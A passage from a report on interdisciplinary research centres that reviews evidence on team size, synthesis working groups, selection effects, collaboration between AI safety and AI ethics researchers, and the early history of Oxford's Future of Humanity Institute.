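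The directors of the Premature Birth Center themselves collected findings from the separate laboratories, translated them for people in other fields and combined them in joint papers. Some scientists were reluctant to put their names on papers they did not fully understand, so one director explained the unfamiliar parts until they felt comfortable. This gave the funder the interdisciplinary publications it wanted, but only the directors understood the whole project. Mäkinen and colleagues doubt that the centre could keep producing such papers if the directors left. An AI institute would have the same problem if its programmers and lawyers wrote separate memos and the director alone turned them into a report.

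Directors also have limited power over the people they depend on, since professors belong to departments and, as Cummings and Kiesler note in a 2011 paper on scientific organisations, centres typically have insecure budgets. At Aarhus, some directors were discouraged because they received nothing for building a centre, and there seemed to be no money to release people from their other duties.

### Size and distance

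Larger groups contain more expertise but are harder to coordinate. A group of 6 people has 15 possible pairs, while a group of 50 has 1,225. In Rhoten's survey, the average researcher had working connections with only 10 to 15 other members, depending on the centre. At that rate, the average researcher in a centre of 50 would have no working connection with at least 34 colleagues.

Rhoten found that centres with 20 or more affiliates had slightly more connections through which people shared information. Smaller centres, and small networks inside large centres, had more connections through which people created knowledge together. A large institute may therefore not need to shrink if it keeps its working teams small.

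Working across universities seems to cause more trouble than working across disciplines. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from a centre for research on evolution, summarises a study of 62 collaborations that the National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose lead researchers came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the others, but those whose lead researchers came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

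Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, found the same problem with multi-university projects in a larger set of 491 projects. Projects did better when their members clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities did less of both and produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. The analysis suggested that poor coordination accounted for the shortfall. Projects were not randomly assigned to universities, however, so something else could have caused both the poor coordination and the shortfall. One researcher told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers had made it impossible to move equipment between two universities on the same project.

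These results support putting an institute in one place, but they are weaker evidence that doing so brings disciplines together, because a project can produce tools and train students while each discipline works separately. Dividing up the tasks helps a project finish, but it can also leave people like Rhoten's engineer, physicist and policy analyst working alone. Members of an integrated project have to divide the work so that some parts depend on one another.

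The National Academies' 2025 report gives a more favourable view of distance, describing teams that cross disciplines, organisations or geographical distances as particularly effective, with higher productivity and scientific impact. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers choose their samples. The report acknowledges that studies of scientific teams rely heavily on publications, and a study that starts with published papers will miss collaborations that never produced one. Cummings and Kiesler started with funded projects, so they could also count the ones that achieved little.

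### Visiting working groups

Synthesis centres avoid some of these problems by hosting temporary groups. A typical working group has 6 to 20 people, who meet for several days at a time over two to three years to combine existing data and ideas. Between meetings they return to their own universities. An AI institute might host a group of biologists, statisticians and lawyers who use existing test results and records of past attacks to work out what evidence a regulator should require before a model is released.

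This format resembles the one Rhoten recommended, a permanent centre with stable management where researchers come for short, intensive stays when a project needs them. The group is small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and nobody has to give up a post in a department. Meeting for days at a time leaves room for informal conversation, and the gaps between meetings let people try out an idea and come back with objections. The researchers in Rhoten's study who felt free to join and leave collaborations reported more progress and satisfaction, although they may have felt freer because their collaborations were going well.

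Working groups also have drawbacks. Their members usually come from several universities, an arrangement that Cummings and Kiesler found hard to coordinate, and a few meetings a year may not be enough to agree on terms. Some of the centres at Aarhus University took years to develop a shared language even though their members worked at the same university. Working groups are also poorly suited to urgent questions about new models, because several generations of models could appear before a group finishes, and the data it needs may not exist until someone tests them. They are better suited to questions that change slowly, such as who should be liable when a model helps a criminal.

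Mixed membership seems to affect what working groups read. In a study summarised by the National Academies, Specht and Crowston (2022) found that groups with members from more disciplines cited a wider range of disciplines, though they may not have combined those disciplines.

### How well the advice has held up

The National Academies' 2025 committee tried to establish which practices help scientific teams. It is most confident about findings from research on teams in general, which spans about a century and many industries. Teams are more likely to achieve their goals when members coordinate, share information, manage conflict, have a common understanding of the task and know who knows what. The doctor at the Premature Birth Center had knowledge that his team needed, but the others either did not realise this or did not think it mattered.

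Researchers have found that teams with stronger "faultlines", the lines along which a team may split into subgroups, tend to have more conflict and perform worse. The Premature Birth Center probably deepened an existing division by giving each type of method its own meeting.

In the committee's view, reasonable evidence supports several practices that follow from this research. Before choosing members, a team's leaders should work out the team's tasks and the skills those tasks require. The members should then develop a shared language, write down how they will work together, and regularly discuss what has gone well or badly.

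It is less certain how far this advice applies to scientists. The National Academies say that much of the evidence for these practices is anecdotal or correlational, and that few experiments have tested them in real scientific teams. A company can define a job and then hire people to do it, but scientists often choose their collaborators first and work out the project together, so they can't analyse the team's tasks before recruiting.

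The few direct tests of training have had modest results. The National Academies describe a study by Hawk and colleagues (2024) of "innovation labs", workshops in which facilitators help early-career researchers develop joint projects. Participants were more likely to intend to apply for grants than scientists who took part in an institute's normal activities, but the two groups differed little or not at all in research productivity or attitudes to collaboration. Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied a workshop of two half-days for academics funded to develop interdisciplinary ideas. Attendees felt more ready to collaborate and trusted one another more, but they were no clearer about their roles, goals or how they would work together.

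## What centres change in their members' research

A good building and well-chosen teams matter only if they lead people to do different research. Researchers have tested whether centres do this by comparing their papers with other papers, comparing members with their own earlier work, and asking members what changed. They mostly find that members collaborate more widely, but the range of subjects in their papers changes much less. It is often unclear whether the centre caused the difference, because centres tend to recruit people who already like working with others.

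### Papers from two synthesis centres

Hackett and colleagues compared 1,526 papers by scientists at two US synthesis centres, NESCent and the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis, with the other 396,852 articles whose topics they had analysed. The centres' papers were published between 1997 and 2013.

| Average per paper | Synthesis centres | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Topics (variety) | 6.75 | 6.18 |
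| Evenness | 0.855 | 0.812 |
| Unweighted distance between topics | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Institutions | 4.48 | 2.81 |
| Citations by 2013 | 82.7 | 42.9 |

The synthesis papers covered about half a topic more and were spread slightly more evenly across their topics. But those topics were more similar to each other, so the overall Rao-Stirling scores were almost the same. Hackett and colleagues had expected the synthesis papers to score higher on all of these measures.

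Some of the extra breadth reflects differences in authorship and the number of references. After the team adjusted for the number of authors, institutions and references, along with the year and main topic, the gap in variety fell from 0.58 topics to 0.20, and the gap in distance fell from 0.044 to 0.009. The remaining gap in variety is about the same as the increase associated in the model with adding six institutions to a paper. Other things being equal, papers with more authors were less diverse. Perhaps large teams mostly divide up similar tasks, or need to have a lot in common to stay together.

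These centres therefore seem to have added a little breadth without connecting distant subjects. That may be enough in ecology, where a question about fish stocks can draw on several neighbouring specialties. AI institutes usually aim to connect fields as far apart as machine learning and law. The results give little reason to expect that working groups alone will achieve this, though groups recruited from more distant fields might do better.

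The synthesis papers also received almost twice as many citations, and their breadth does not seem to explain this. Across the whole sample, more diverse papers received fewer citations on all seven measures of diversity, after the researchers allowed for journal, topic, team size and references. Each extra topic went with about 2.5 per cent fewer citations, so the synthesis papers' extra topics would have predicted one or two per cent fewer citations, but they received about two-thirds more than comparable papers.

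Hackett and colleagues think the meetings may help, because people who spend days together build trust and have time to settle disagreements about methods. But the large citation advantage could also have come from choosing good projects and good people. Advisory boards at synthesis centres choose between competing proposals, and the centres pay some attention to whether prospective members will collaborate well. Many groups also combine existing data sets, and scientists tend to cite that kind of paper heavily wherever its authors work. The team found similar results with a smaller, matched comparison group, but did not control for the type of paper or the authors' earlier records.

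### Before and after joining

Comparing members' work before and after they joined avoids part of this problem. Bishop (2013), in *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities*, followed 46 faculty members from six working groups at the National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS) in Tennessee, where she worked. All of them joined in 2009, so she compared their publications from 2007–08 with those from 2010–11.

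Membership was associated with 40 per cent more co-authors, from 45 per cent more institutions and 21 per cent more countries. Members did not publish more (276 articles before and 272 after), and the number of subject categories they published in did not change significantly. The mix of subjects shifted somewhat, with ecology falling from 45 to 39 per cent of articles and mathematical and computational biology rising from 5 to 9 per cent. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014) describes a moderate effect on publishing in new fields. This is a fair description of the shift towards mathematics, but the balance of members' subjects changed more than the range did.

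The increase in co-authors may also be less impressive than it looks. The groups had between 12 and 21 participants, so one paper signed by a whole group could give each member a dozen or more new co-authors. Bishop had no comparison group, so couldn't subtract any increase that would have happened anyway. The "after" period was also early. One group was still meeting in September 2011, so its main papers may have come later.

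Interviews with six participants help explain the differences between groups. Members whose work had changed most said they had collaborated with people they would not otherwise have met, in groups with a clear leader and a welcoming atmosphere. In the least successful case, the mix of people was wrong and the leaders did not follow through on tasks.

In *Superstars in the making?*, Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018) used far more data. They examined Stanford University records from 1993 to 2014 to see whether professors who joined an interdisciplinary centre one year were more active the next. They counted publications, grants, inventions, students, awards, media mentions and funding. Centres selected professors who were already productive, and these professors then became even more active on a broad range of outcomes. Their activity increased more than that of professors with joint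 or courtesy appointments in a second department.

This is some of the better evidence that centres do more than recruit successful people. But a professor may join a centre because a large project is about to start, in which case next year's grants and papers would have increased anyway. One year is also a short time to learn to work with another discipline. And the outcomes measure how much professors did, not whether they combined disciplines, so a centre full of productive professors who each stay within their own discipline could score well on all of them.

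An average increase can also depend heavily on a few people. *Streams of Thought* (Rawlings, McFarland and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,007 Stanford professors between 1997 and 2006, when the university was investing heavily in multidisciplinary research. Collaboration became denser and connected more of the university's divisions. But "star" researchers led the change, and citations between colleagues became more concentrated around them. If the same happened at an AI institute, its statistics might show many links between law and computer science even if they all ran through one professor.

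### What members say

Members are more enthusiastic about centres than the publication data would suggest. *A study of faculty perceptions and engagement with interdisciplinary research* (Bolger, 2020) surveyed 209 faculty members at sustainability institutes at Arizona State, Columbia and Cornell. On average, 84 per cent said that membership had given them more opportunities to work outside their discipline than their department could have offered. That average gives the three institutes equal weight. The figure for all respondents pooled together is about 81 per cent, because the largest group, at Arizona State, was the least positive.

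Only 25 to 50 per cent of the members at each institute completed the survey, and people who valued their institute were probably more likely to do so. To answer the question, respondents also had to imagine what would have happened without their institute. Bolger found that 95 per cent worked with people outside their discipline and that 55 per cent worked across the divide between the natural sciences and the social sciences or humanities. These high figures include professors who would have done the same work anyway.

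Other answers were more guarded. Only 17 per cent said the institute's support was always important to their interdisciplinary research, while 26 per cent said usually and 42 per cent said sometimes. Several complained that the institutes' seed grants had gone to superficial or "name-only" interdisciplinary projects.

Surveys and publication data may differ partly because members exaggerate, but publication data also miss some changes. The Environmental Center scientist who chose different problems after working with economists, for example, could have done so without publishing in a new subject category. *Researchers Report Stronger Interdisciplinary Capacities by Participating in a Long-Term Cross-Disciplinary Team* (2026) draws on 12 years of surveys and interviews with members of one team, who believed they had become better at communicating with other disciplines and with the public.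 A count of papers would not detect such an improvement.

Surveys are therefore good evidence that members value the opportunities a centre offers, but poor evidence that those opportunities changed their research, unless someone also checks the research.

### Fewer papers, more citations

*Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015) found that scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published slightly fewer articles but were cited more. It studied 854 scientists at 52 US university centres partly funded by companies. It measured how interdisciplinary about 32,000 of their papers were by applying a version of Rao-Stirling diversity to the papers' references. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity had published 24 articles and received 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile.

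Leahey and colleagues also compared each scientist's output across years and found that people published less in the years when their papers were more interdisciplinary. Lasting differences in ability can't explain this pattern, so the lower output isn't simply a result of less productive people choosing interdisciplinary topics.

Combining distant fields seems to reduce how much scientists publish. When the team counted the fields a scientist cited, ignoring how far apart they were, scientists who cited more fields published more. So did those who wrote separate papers in different fields. Only those who combined distant fields within a paper published less. An institute that judges its staff by the number of papers therefore rewards them for working side by side and penalises them for integrating their work.

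The delay seems to come more from learning and coordination than from hostile reviewers. Across 711 articles in two journals, a paper's diversity score did not predict how long it spent under review. Among scientists' working papers, those that eventually reached a journal were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that did not. Leahey also interviewed scholars who had trained in a second field after getting tenure. One, who moved between philosophy and mathematics, called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain".

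The drawback was smaller for people who kept working with the same collaborators, which is a reason to keep a good team together after its first project. It also nearly disappeared in fields where interdisciplinary work was already common, such as the life sciences. Perhaps those fields train people better for it, though they may also combine subjects that are easier to combine.

Centres themselves did not seem to help. Leahey and colleagues compared papers from the five years before a centre's founding with those from the five years after, and found no significant change in the penalty for interdisciplinary work or in its citation benefit. The scientists' papers became slightly more interdisciplinary, but so did science in general. This test could miss a small effect, and industry-backed engineering centres may differ from institutes that include lawyers and philosophers. Still, the result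 is some evidence against expecting a centre to make joint work easier, as the scientist who joined the Biotech Center did.

### Whether interdisciplinary papers are a gamble

Leahey and colleagues also found that citations varied more for interdisciplinary work. For scientists with at least two papers of each type, the standard deviation of citations was 30.4 among their more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 among the others. They concluded that such work produces both more highly cited papers and more papers that are rarely cited.

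There is better evidence for more highly cited papers than for more failures. Citation counts are so uneven that a few very successful papers can raise the standard deviation a lot, even if no more papers fail. Berkes and colleagues defined failures as papers with 11 or fewer citations and found that biomedical papers that were more interdisciplinary were less likely to fail. About two-thirds of that advantage came from the poor results of papers that cited nothing outside their main discipline, so citing some outside work may bring most of the benefit.

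The evidence on whether diversity brings more citations overall is less clear. *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) compared papers by the same person, using 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida. Papers that cited more disciplines received more citations, but those that divided their references more evenly, or cited more distant disciplines, received fewer. These results conflict with Hackett and colleagues' findings on the number of topics and Leahey and colleagues' findings on distant fields.

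The three teams studied different researchers, and Hackett's team scored text while the other two scored references, so their results need not match. But if the choice of formula determines whether integration appears to raise or lower citations, an institute should not treat high citation counts as a sign of integration or low counts as a sign of failure. Fontana and colleagues found that papers whose references were spread more evenly across disciplines received fewer citations in total, but from a wider range of disciplines. For work meant to inform several professions, that range might matter more than the total.

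### What happens to the researchers

The career risks are greatest at the beginning. Berkes and colleagues ranked biomedical researchers by how far the papers they wrote around the time of their doctorate cited outside their main discipline. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 per cent had stopped publishing after about 8 years, whereas more than half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers were still publishing after 20 years. The most specialised quarter also stopped earlier than the moderate group, so extreme specialisation also looks risky. Some of those who stopped may have moved to good jobs in companies or government, where people publish less.

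Those who stayed tended to drift back towards a single discipline. Interdisciplinary research grew anyway because specialists broadened their work later in their careers. This could be a reason for an institute to hire established specialists and let them branch out, instead of relying on students and postdocs as the Biotech Center did. But interdisciplinary papers improved the chance of avoiding a flop slightly less for researchers who started as specialists.

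Changing departments is common and has fewer drawbacks than changing subject. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore examined 107,039 tenure-track US professors and found that 37 per cent worked in a different field from their doctorate. These professors took an average of 1.8 years longer to get their first tenure-track post, but in the following five years they published 6.3 per cent more than comparable colleagues who had stayed in their field.

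This is consistent with Leahey and colleagues' findings, because 77.5 per cent of those who changed fields kept working on the same kind of topic. A statistician who already works on genes, for example, can move to a biology department without learning a new subject. The extra productivity was concentrated among people who kept their topic. Those who changed topic published slightly less than people who stayed in their field, though the difference was not statistically significant. A list of staff trained in other disciplines is therefore weak evidence that an institute has changed anyone's research. The institute may have hired people who changed their research years earlier or never changed it.

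In a smaller sample from Florida, Fontana and colleagues found that researchers whose papers drew on more disciplines won more grants but earned lower wages, after allowing for academic age. If this pattern is general, a university gains from the grants while the researcher bears part of the cost through lower wages.

### The selection problem

A selection effect is a difference that arises because a centre attracts or picks certain people or projects, not because it changes them. Suppose members of a new AI centre each write four papers a year with people from other disciplines, while researchers elsewhere each write one. The centre seems to add three papers a year per member. If the members were already writing three before they joined, it added only one. And if similar researchers who never joined went from three to three and a half over the same period, it added about half a paper.

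Several kinds of selection make a centre look more effective than it is. Directors invite people with a reputation for collaborating, and people who dislike meetings stay away. Some people join with a joint project already in mind, and those who find the centre useless leave before anyone surveys them. Selection can also hide a real benefit, for instance if a centre attracts people who already found it hard to publish because their work is unusual.

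The evidence on how strongly centres select their members is mixed. Biancani and colleagues found that Stanford's centres attracted productive professors. The scientists in Leahey and colleagues' sample were older, more often male and more productive than US scientists in general, but their papers combined slightly less unusual sets of journals than the average paper. *Encouraging Innovation* (2022) found that professors who joined interdisciplinary teams and won a university's internal funding were no more or less likely to be "superstars". A grant competition may attract a wider range of people than a centre that invites its members. For a study of collaboration, selection on productivity matters less than selection on how much people already like to collaborate, which universities rarely record.

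### Study designs that reduce it

Three designs deal with different parts of the problem:

| Design | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after joining | Lasting differences between people | General trends, and joining just as a project takes off |
| Members and matched non-members | Differences in whatever the evaluator matches on | Differences nobody recorded |
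| Accepted and rejected applicants | Differences in the wish to join | The reviewers' preference for stronger proposals |

Bishop's study and Leahey and colleagues' check both compare the same people before and after joining a centre. Biancani and colleagues took a related approach, following professors from year to year. These comparisons work poorly for an institute that hires full-time staff straight after their doctorates, because those staff have little earlier work to compare.

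Matching needs more data but suits any university with good records. An evaluator would pair each member with a non-member who has the same field, career stage, output and past number of collaborators in other disciplines, then compare how much the two changed. Of the studies discussed here, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore matched people most carefully, pairing professors by field, gender, career age and the prestige of the hiring department. But they studied hiring, not centres, and they say they still can't tell whether crossing fields made people more productive or whether more productive people were more likely to cross fields.

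Rejected applicants are a better comparison group because they also wanted to join. The fairest comparison is between applicants just above and just below the cut-off, whom the reviewers considered almost equally good. If a synthesis centre ranked 100 proposals and funded the top 20, an evaluator might compare the groups ranked 16th to 20th with those ranked 21st to 25th. Ten groups are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the evaluator would have to combine several years or several centres. Drawing lots among the proposals near the cut-off would be better still, because chance would then decide which groups got in.

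Some rejected applicants would find other money and do the project anyway. The comparison would still be valid, because a funder wants to know what the centre adds to what people would have done without it.

None of the centre studies discussed here compared accepted with rejected applicants in this way, although some of the necessary records exist. Synthesis centres review competing proposals, and *Encouraging Innovation* used one university's records of applications for internal funding. The evaluator would also need a better measure of outcomes than the number of papers or citations. Expert readers could apply the removal question to a sample of work from both groups, without knowing which applicants the centre had accepted.

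## How far AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together

Members of the centres described in the previous section changed their co-authors more than their subjects. In AI, the value of such new collaborations would depend on how often the people an institute brings together would have worked together without it. Most of the evidence on this concerns two communities, AI safety and AI ethics.

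AI safety and AI ethics researchers clashed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society, but who thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the quarrel in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*.

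Bristow and colleagues argue that the debate is not a simple split between two camps. The linguist Emily Bender, in a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, rejected the word "schism" as ahistorical because it implies that the two groups were once one. These objections matter because measuring the gap requires first sorting people into two groups.

### The co-authorship study

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, nine covering machine learning or language processing and three specialising in AI ethics or security. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety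 nor ethics, which left 6,442.

They classified a paper as safety if it had only safety keywords, ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They classified authors the same way, using the combined keywords of all their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had co-written a paper.

The main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that connect researchers in the same community. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla work on safety, while Dev and Ella work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all co-authored papers with one another, and Dev has co-authored with both Ella and Carla. Four of the five links are within a community, so homophily is 80 per cent. It would be about 40 per cent if all ten possible pairs were equally likely to collaborate. Anna can reach Ella in three steps, through Carla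 and Dev, and every path between the communities runs through those two.

In the real network, homophily was 83.1 per cent. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent led to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily there was 71.2 per cent overall but 46.5 per cent for safety papers, so more than half of those papers' links led outside the safety group.

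They also calculated what share of author pairs could reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the safety–ethics pairs, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other. If the labels had been random, 21.5 per cent would have been, so this is evidence of some separation. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-community pairs and the average for pairs within a community was no longer statistically significant.

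### How much of the gap is real

Homophily was 83.1 per cent, well above the roughly 50 per cent expected from these numbers if people had chosen co-authors without regard to community. But this comparison depends on how the mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the network, were counted.

The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation included no mixed authors. For every 100 links between safety researchers, a rate of 73.5 per cent implies 36 links to other people. If all 36 went to ethics researchers, a rate of 68.2 per cent implies 77 links between ethics researchers. That puts 177 of 213 links within a community, or 83.1 per cent, which matches the headline figure. Any links to mixed authors would have lowered the overall percentage. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either dropped the mixed authors or classified each as a safety or ethics researcher. If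 they dropped them, the headline figure leaves out half of the authors, including those most likely to have worked in both communities. If they classified them, some of the "safety researchers" also write about ethics.

The mixed label isn't reliable evidence of work across the two fields either. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any paper on machine learning. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers afterwards, but keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

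Labelling authors by the same papers that link them is also somewhat circular. If two people write a safety paper together and each has only one other paper, the joint paper determines much of both their labels, so they are likely to get the same label whatever their backgrounds. Roytburg and Miller tested their results by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct for the circularity, because it breaks the connection between labels and papers.

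The evidence that a few people connect the two communities is even weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and on 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's structure, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. Only about five percentage points have to do with safety and ethics. For the top 5 per cent of authors, the figures were 88.1 and 86.4 per cent. The abstract gives this last result for 5 per cent of papers, but the table gives it for authors.

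A bigger problem for assessing institutes is that safety and ethics are research communities, not disciplines. Two computer scientists count as a cross-community pair if one studies reward hacking and the other studies biased hiring software, whereas a lawyer and a computer scientist who both work on algorithmic bias count as members of the same community, even though their paper might integrate their disciplines well. Homophily of 83.1 per cent therefore doesn't show how much interdisciplinary work happens inside each community.

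The study also measures links with governance research poorly. It includes no law, policy or philosophy journals, where many potential recruits to an institute would publish. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating dangerous models may count as ethics or mixed even if everyone involved considers it safety research.

### What other studies add

Counts of co-authored papers can miss researchers who read and use each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for this kind of exchange in 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concepts, methods or problems. On both measures, 59 papers (1.7 per cent)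 scored high. Another 72 combined material from both fields without engaging much with the other field's positions, and 32 engaged with the other field mainly to attack it. The remaining 95.4 per cent scored low on both measures.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this large group "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't establish that it is deliberate. A paper about the circuits inside a language model may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the scoring model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their ratings. Even if the scores were far off, papers that combine the fields would still be rare.

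About 31 per cent of such papers covered moral reasoning, compared with about 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. Some examined whose moral views a model should follow, using a safety technique for training models. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, although 20 per cent of the disengaged papers did. This looks like a missed opportunity, because safeguards can have side effects that ethics researchers study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work which found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and testing only for toxicity would not reveal that bias.

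The fields also use different evidence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. They found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and that 11 per cent mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. This last difference is partly due to their definition of ethics research as research on harms to people and groups. They also put each paper in only one category, so they could not count papers that belonged to both.

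*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers: 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 in ethics or philosophy. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than the social and governance researchers. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one area, which supports Bristow and colleagues' doubts that researchers fall into two camps.

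Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was set up to bring the safety and ethics communities together. Its participants are probably more open to collaboration than most, yet the technical researchers' score was still low. One interviewee said that the bridging at the conference "didn't quite work this year", and another said that the safety groups had "money and presence". Sharing a venue evidently does not guarantee joint work, just as scheduled meetings did not at the Premature Birth Center.

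### Why the communities stay apart

AI safety developed partly outside universities. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of threats to human existence. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

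These activities reinforce one another. In Ahmed and colleagues' illustration, a computer science student joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety research there. The student never needs to meet an ethicist or a lawyer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) infers a risk of monoculture from their study and notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. A sociologist joining an AI institute would start with little trust or reputation in that community.

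Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in depth, so their work can't show that the safety community is more closed. Separation may also have had advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Researchers on both sides also have principled reasons to keep their distance. Many in AI ethics believe that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of those harms. Silva and Oduro object to how safety researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe. Leading developers' safety policies mostly set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control,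 but not for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions. Someone with these views might reasonably worry that joining a safety institute would support the wrong priorities.

Safety researchers often reply that the stakes are unequal. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical complaint, which is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to implement in a model.

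These arguments are mainly about priorities, and they are weaker as reasons not to work together. Even if extinction is the greater danger, a safety researcher might still need a social scientist to find out how people misuse a model. The complaint about vagueness is, if anything, a reason to collaborate, because an engineer and an ethicist could work out a precise requirement together. The ethicists' worry about resources is harder to dismiss, but it depends on whether the money would otherwise have gone to their work.

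A better argument for some separation is that independent groups may notice different problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but accept that forcing a synthesis could dilute both fields. This suggests that an institute should choose questions that the two communities need to work on together, and otherwise leave people to their own research.

Funding and supervision are more mundane obstacles. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Junior researchers described supervisors who opposed research with human participants. An institute could help by paying for such studies and giving students a second supervisor.

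### How to test whether institutes help

Roytburg and Miller blame the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research on "institutional geography", meaning separate conferences, funding and departments. Institutes are meant to close this gap, but Roytburg and Miller did not record where authors worked, so their study can't show whether any institute does so or what share of the links between the two communities comes from institutes.

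To find out, an analyst would add each author's employer in each year and the dates when authors joined and left institutes. The analyst would also classify authors by something other than their joint papers, such as the field of their doctorate or what they published before joining an institute. The data would have to include journals and reports in law, policy and philosophy.

The next step is to compare the co-author links within an institute with those its membership makes possible. An institute with 12 technical researchers and 8 lawyers and philosophers has 190 possible pairs, of which 96 include one person from each group. If members chose co-authors regardless of background, about half of their links would be between the two groups. A figure of 10 per cent would suggest that the groups mostly work separately.

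A high figure could still be a selection effect, so the analyst would need to compare members with similar researchers who never joined. It would also help to remove all papers by an institute's members from the wider network and count the paths between the fields that disappear. Removing any prolific group breaks some paths, so the analyst should compare this count with the count after removing an equally prolific group of researchers from ordinary departments.

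## What academic AI risk centres have produced

Until someone runs such a comparison, the best evidence on academic AI risk centres is their histories and published work. These centres are university institutes that study severe or long-term risks from AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran from 2005 to 2024, has left the fullest record.

Most of that record comes from insiders. Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, draws on interviews with former staff, some of whom criticised how FHI was run. Ough also sent Oxford detailed questions, and the university replied with the three-sentence statement it had issued when FHI closed.

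### How money and hiring shaped FHI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with three years of funding from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union paid for its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. Staff did what the grant required while trying to keep time for the questions they cared about. They also had to write papers that other academics would recognise, partly because outside professors sat on the panels that appointed them.

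Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that staff may have written a fair amount of this to satisfy grants, so the count may overstate how good a start it was.

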